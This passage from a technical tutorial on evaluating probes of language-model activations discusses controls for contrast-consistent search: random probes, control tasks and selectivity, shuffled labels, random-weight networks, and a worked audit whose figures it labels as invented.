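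Accuracy alone does not reveal whether a probe has collapsed to a constant output. A CCS probe with constant output has a loss of at least 0.2, so researchers should also measure the loss on held-out questions and check how widely the outputs spread. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting hallucinations (false or unsupported statements by language models), includes CCS as a baseline. Its code gives a text a score of 0.5 if the probe fails numerically. If the probe fails on every text, its AUROC is 0.5, the same as for random guessing, but checking the spread of the scores distinguishes the two.

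Scores can be widely spread without the confidence being meaningful. Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to mathematics problems with political value judgements, which have no correct answer, and measured how much of the variance in the scores came from the mathematics. A share of about half would mean the scores varied as much on the political claims as on the mathematics. No unsupervised method reached 60%, although some ranked the mathematical solutions with an AUROC above 0.8.

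To rule out a lucky initialisation, researchers can report the accuracy and held-out loss of every seed, so that readers can see whether the low-loss runs were also the accurate ones. The choice of layer can introduce luck in the same way. Canavan and colleagues used the layer at which CCS did best on the unmodified mathematics problems, and Wen and colleagues reported the best CCS accuracy over all layers. Both choices rely on labels, so researchers need to select the baseline's layer in the same way.

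Random probes, tested under the same conditions as the trained probe, show how much of the accuracy comes from salience alone. The supervised ceiling, measured on held-out questions, shows whether the activations contain the information the probe is meant to find.

To check whether a probe has found the wrong feature, researchers can insert a known distractor and score the probe separately against the distractor and the correct answers. A third score, against the combination of the two, would catch probes that had learned something like "positive with Banana or negative with Shed", where Banana and Shed are the distractor words.

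### Control tasks and selectivity

Supervised probes have a related problem. High accuracy might mean that the activations represent a property, or only that the probe learned the task from its labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe learns from its labels.

Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe reads a word's activation from ELMo, an early language model, and predicts one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or adjective. The control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random tag and keeps that tag wherever the word occurs, so "cat" might count as a verb in every sentence. The random tags have about the same frequencies as the real ones. Knowing grammar doesn't help with this task, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag.

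The control gives each word one random tag and uses it for every occurrence, so a probe that memorises the tags in training can also predict them for familiar words in new sentences. The control score therefore estimates how much test accuracy memorisation could provide. If every occurrence had its own random tag, nothing learned in training would help with new sentences, and all probes would score at chance on them.

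Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe beats the linear one by only 0.1 points on real tags but by more than 20 on random ones, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units made the probe more selective and barely lowered its accuracy. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the input and hidden layers during training, did not reliably help, although it was the usual way to restrain probes at the time.

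Low selectivity does not prove that a probe memorised the real task. Barez and colleagues say it leaves open whether the probe used relevant structure or something spurious. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. This would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but other experiments in the paper had pointed to the opposite conclusion. The paper questions a more basic assumption, that activations cannot contain the control task. A random tag depends only on the word, and activations often identify the word, so a high control score does not have to come from the probe's capacity.

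A control task should test for the specific shortcut that researchers suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether transplanting an activation from a model's written reasoning will recover the correct answer. Transplants from earlier positions in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting the position.

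The paper uses two controls. One gives all activations at a position the same random label, which a probe can predict only by recognising the position. The other shuffles the real labels within each position, which preserves the success rate at each position but breaks the link between labels and individual activations. All 50 probes at the main layers had a higher AUROC with the real labels than with the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, so they had learned more than position.

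### Control tasks for a probe without labels

CCS trains without labels, so replacing them has no effect on training. A control task therefore needs to be adapted for CCS. There are at least two ways to do this, but neither is established practice.

The first control, like Hewitt and Liang's, tests what the probe could memorise. Researchers assign random answers to the questions, train a supervised linear probe to predict them, and compute its CCS loss. If this loss is close to zero on the training pairs, a low training loss is no evidence that CCS has found knowledge. The earlier counting argument predicts a near-zero loss for small datasets. In that case, researchers should compare losses on held-out pairs, where CCS ought to have a clearly lower loss than the probes trained on random answers.

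The second control puts the random label into the text. The experiment with "Banana" and "Shed" comes close to this, since it assigns each question a random label and writes it into the prompt. Subtracting the accuracy on the extra word from the accuracy on the correct answer shows which of the two available features the probe tends to learn, whereas Hewitt and Liang's selectivity concerns how much a probe can memorise. On Chinchilla's film reviews, the probes that learned the word would score about 50 − 100 = −50. A difference near zero is ambiguous, because the probe may have learned neither feature or a combination of both.

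### Shuffled labels

A simpler control shuffles the correct labels among the examples. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), which tests geographical knowledge, retrains its probes on ten random shuffles and averages the results. It also defines the error reduction

1 − (error on the real task)/(error on the control task)

A probe with 10% error on the real labels and 50% on shuffled ones has an error reduction of 80%. This is easier to interpret than the difference between the two error rates when the control error varies between tasks.

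For CCS, shuffling the labels changes only the scoring, but it can still show how much accuracy could come from chance. Suppose researchers tried ten seeds at 30 layers and reported the best test accuracy. They can keep the answers of all 300 probes, shuffle the test labels, choose the best probe and sign again, and record its accuracy. Repeating this 1,000 times shows how high the best accuracy tends to be when the probes' answers are unrelated to the labels. Each shuffle has to apply to all 300 probes at once, because many of them give similar answers and so provide fewer than 300 independent chances of a high score.

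If the real score is higher than nearly all the shuffled scores, luck is an unlikely explanation. Salience could still explain the result, since random probes on easy datasets would pass the same test.

Shuffled labels are more directly useful for checking the supervised ceiling. A ceiling measured on the training data means very little if shuffled labels give nearly as high a score. On held-out questions, the shuffled score should be close to 50%.

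Datasets with several phrasings of each question need a control closer to Hewitt and Liang's, in which all phrasings of a question share one random label. If the supervised probe then scores above chance on the test texts, phrasings of the same question have probably ended up in both the training and the test set, so the probe can reuse the labels it learned for those questions in training.

### Networks with random weights

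A random probe is an untrained direction in a trained language model. The opposite control is a probe trained as usual on a language model with random weights. It tests whether the language model's training produced the signal.

As a control, Hewitt and Liang fed ELMo's trained word vectors into an untrained recurrent network, which randomly mixes information between the words of a sentence, and trained linear probes on its outputs.

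| | Tagging accuracy (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 31.4 |

Hewitt and Liang argue that the second layer of ELMo has learned more about parts of speech than its 0.3-point lead over the untrained network might suggest. Probes on the second layer are much worse at memorising random tags, so they apparently rely less on recognising individual words and more on something the network has learned. The gap was also larger on a harder task, finding the word on which each word grammatically depends. The untrained network reached 79.9% on this task, and the two ELMo layers reached 89.7% and 84.5%.

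Contrast pairs should make a random network less of a threat, as a short argument shows. Suppose a network's activation were simply the sum of one vector for the question and another for the answer:

x+ = q + a(Yes) and x− = q + a(No)

If a network represented each text as the sum of a question vector q and an answer vector, mean-centring the activations separately for each answer would reduce both texts in a pair to q minus the average q. No probe could then tell them apart, so a probe can succeed only if the network combines question and answer in some way other than addition. Random networks also do this, because their layers are nonlinear. Even tiny differences can affect the probe's prediction, which depends only on which text scores higher. How much a random network contributes therefore has to be measured on each dataset.

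Researchers also have to decide which weights to randomise. Keeping the trained token vectors, as Hewitt and Liang kept the word vectors, tests whether the signal depends on training the later layers, while randomising everything tests whether it depends on any training at all. In both cases the random network needs its own centring and supervised ceiling. Preferably, researchers should also repeat the control with several seeds, since the network's weights are also drawn at random.

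If CCS works equally well on the random network, its accuracy is not evidence of anything the model learned. If its accuracy falls to chance there, the original result depended on training, but the probe may still have found sentiment or a common opinion instead of truth.

### A worked audit

The numbers in this example are invented. Two research teams each train CCS with ten seeds on 600 questions, test on 400 others, and report 88% accuracy for the seed with the lowest loss. For every probe, they choose the sign that gives the higher test accuracy. For the distractor test, they add one of two random words to each prompt and retrain the probes.

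| Invented results | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest-loss seed | 88% | 88% |
| All ten seeds | two at 52–54%, eight at 86–89% | all at 87–89% |
| Held-out loss | 0.12–0.14 for the two poor seeds, 0.04–0.06 for the rest | 0.04–0.06 |
| 1,000 random probes | median 55%, highest 74% | median 78%, 230 reach at least 88% |
| Supervised ceiling | 91% | 91% |
| Distractor test, correct answer (median) | 84% | 51% |
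| Distractor test, extra word (median) | 52% | 99% |
| Random network, CCS (median) | 53% | 86% |
| Random network, supervised ceiling | 58% | 89% |

The loss is well below 0.2 for both teams, so neither probe has collapsed. The ceilings are also equal. At 88% accuracy on 400 questions, the standard error is about 1.6 points, so both probes are close to the best a linear probe could do.

Team B's results look better on seeds alone, because every run succeeds. Two of Team A's runs fail, but those runs also have a higher held-out loss, so the team could have discarded them without labels.

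None of Team A's 1,000 random directions comes near 88% accuracy, so training found a direction that random sampling would almost never find. With the median random probe as the control, training cuts Team A's error from 45% to 12%, a 73% reduction, and Team B's from 22% to 12%, a 45% reduction. CCS training made Team B's result more reliable, but almost a quarter of the random probes do at least as well as the trained one.

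The distractor test adds an irrelevant word to the input. It shows that the correct answer is prominent enough in Team A's activations for probes to still detect it, whereas Team B's probes detect the added word instead.

Team B's CCS probes score 88% on the trained model and 86% on the random network, which has learned nothing. The 88% is therefore not evidence of knowledge in the model, and the wording of the questions seems to give the answers away. For Team A, both CCS and the supervised probe do poorly on the random network, so the trained model must have learned something that distinguishes the right answers. Team A can conclude that CCS finds this feature in most runs, but not yet that the feature is truth, because the audit tested only one distractor.

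Suppose instead that Team B's random probes had kept their high scores but CCS had scored only 53% on the random network. The random network is a baseline for the language model, so the low score would show that the model had learned the feature. The random probes are a baseline for the probing method, and their high scores would show that the feature was very salient and that CCS training still added little.

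### What recent CCS studies report

Few studies run all the controls. The table compares what four papers report in their main text, with Farquhar et al. (2023) as the reference point.

| | Seeds | Random probe | Supervised ceiling | Test for a wrong feature | Random network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farquhar and colleagues | All 50 | Yes | Yes, on training data | Inserted words and opinions | No |
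| Schouten and Bloem | Lowest, median and highest of 30 | No | No | Inspection of high-scoring texts | No |
| *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* | Average of 10 | No | No | "not" replaced by a meaningless token | No |
| Canavan and colleagues | No count given | Yes | Yes | Inserted and naturally competing features | No |

OpenHalDet keeps the restart with the lowest CCS loss, as Burns and colleagues did in 2022, so its results don't show how much the restarts vary. It chooses the sign using labels from the training split, which is better than using test-set labels as the original method did.

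The polarity-aware paper, presented at AAAI in 2026, shows why controls matter. It applies CCS to pairs of harmful and safe statements in 16 language models to test whether a model's internal representations treat them as opposites. Each statement appears once with "Yes" and once with "No", which gives four probabilities per pair. Two measures summarise these probabilities: Polar Consistency, which compares agreeing with one statement to rejecting its opposite, and the Contradiction Index, which is high when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both.

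The paper's main control replaces "not" with the token "ttt", so that a sentence and its negation no longer have opposite meanings. In the larger models, this replacement changed the two measures by an average of 0.274 and 0.322, while rephrasing the statements changed them by only 0.030 and 0.073. The paper concludes that the signals reflect knowledge encoded in the model and are not artefacts.

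The control partly supports this. A probe that merely detected the word "not" would also be only about 53% accurate at separating harmful statements from safe ones, because "not" occurs in 52.8% of the harmful statements and 47.5% of the safe ones. But replacing "not" removes the difference in meaning, so a probe that tracked offensiveness or social approval would react in the same way as one that tracked what the model represents as true.

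The choice of sign is a further problem because the CCS loss doesn't distinguish a model that believes the safe statement from one that believes the harmful statement. In the paper's illustration of the first case, the four probabilities are 0.92, 0.08, 0.11 and 0.89. Reversing the probe's sign gives 0.08, 0.92, 0.89 and 0.11, which is close to the paper's illustration of the second case (0.14, 0.86, 0.91 and 0.09). The method can therefore show that a probe separates harmful from safe statements, but not which of them the model believes.

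A random-probe baseline would also help interpret the accuracies. The paper's comparison with "ttt" includes only results with at least 62.5% accuracy. On the two main datasets, about 52% of the layers in the larger models exceeded that level. By the earlier formula for random probes, an untrained direction would pass this threshold about half the time if harmfulness accounted for a fifth of the variation within the pairs. The true share is unknown, so the layers that pass might be ones where CCS learned something or just ones where harmfulness is salient.

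Averaging ten runs also hides differences between seeds. An average of 70% could come from ten runs at 70%, or from five at 90% and five at 50%. The paper finds higher accuracy in models trained to follow instructions. Without a supervised ceiling, this could mean that these models contain more information about harm, or that the same information has become more prominent.

### When there are no correct answers

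Most of these controls need labels, because computing a probe's accuracy, comparing it with random probes and measuring a ceiling all require the correct answers. Unsupervised probing is most attractive when nobody knows those answers. Canavan and colleagues warn that a method's failure could then go unnoticed until it causes serious harm.

Researchers can still check the held-out loss, the spread of the outputs, the agreement between seeds and the eigenvalue spectrum without labels. They can also compute the distractor score, because they know which word they inserted. Team B could have discovered without any labels that its probes followed the inserted word 99% of the time.

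Team B could also have compared the answers its CCS probes gave on the trained model and on the random network. If the two sets of answers agreed on, say, 93% of the questions, the method would hardly have needed the trained model. Another label-free check is to reword the prompt and count how many answers change. Farquhar and colleagues point out that an instruction to read questions literally should make no difference to a probe that detects knowledge.

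These checks can expose a failure, but passing them does not confirm that a probe tracks truth. A probe that tracks widely held human beliefs could also have a low loss, give similar results across seeds and answer consistently when questions are reworded. Its signal would also be absent from a random network, because a model has to learn what people believe.

Researchers can run the full audit on easier questions with known answers, then use the probe on the hard ones. This assumes that the same feature dominates in both sets. The assumption is least safe when the model encodes the correct answer to a question that people get wrong, because truth and human opinion coincide on most easy questions and differ only on hard ones.
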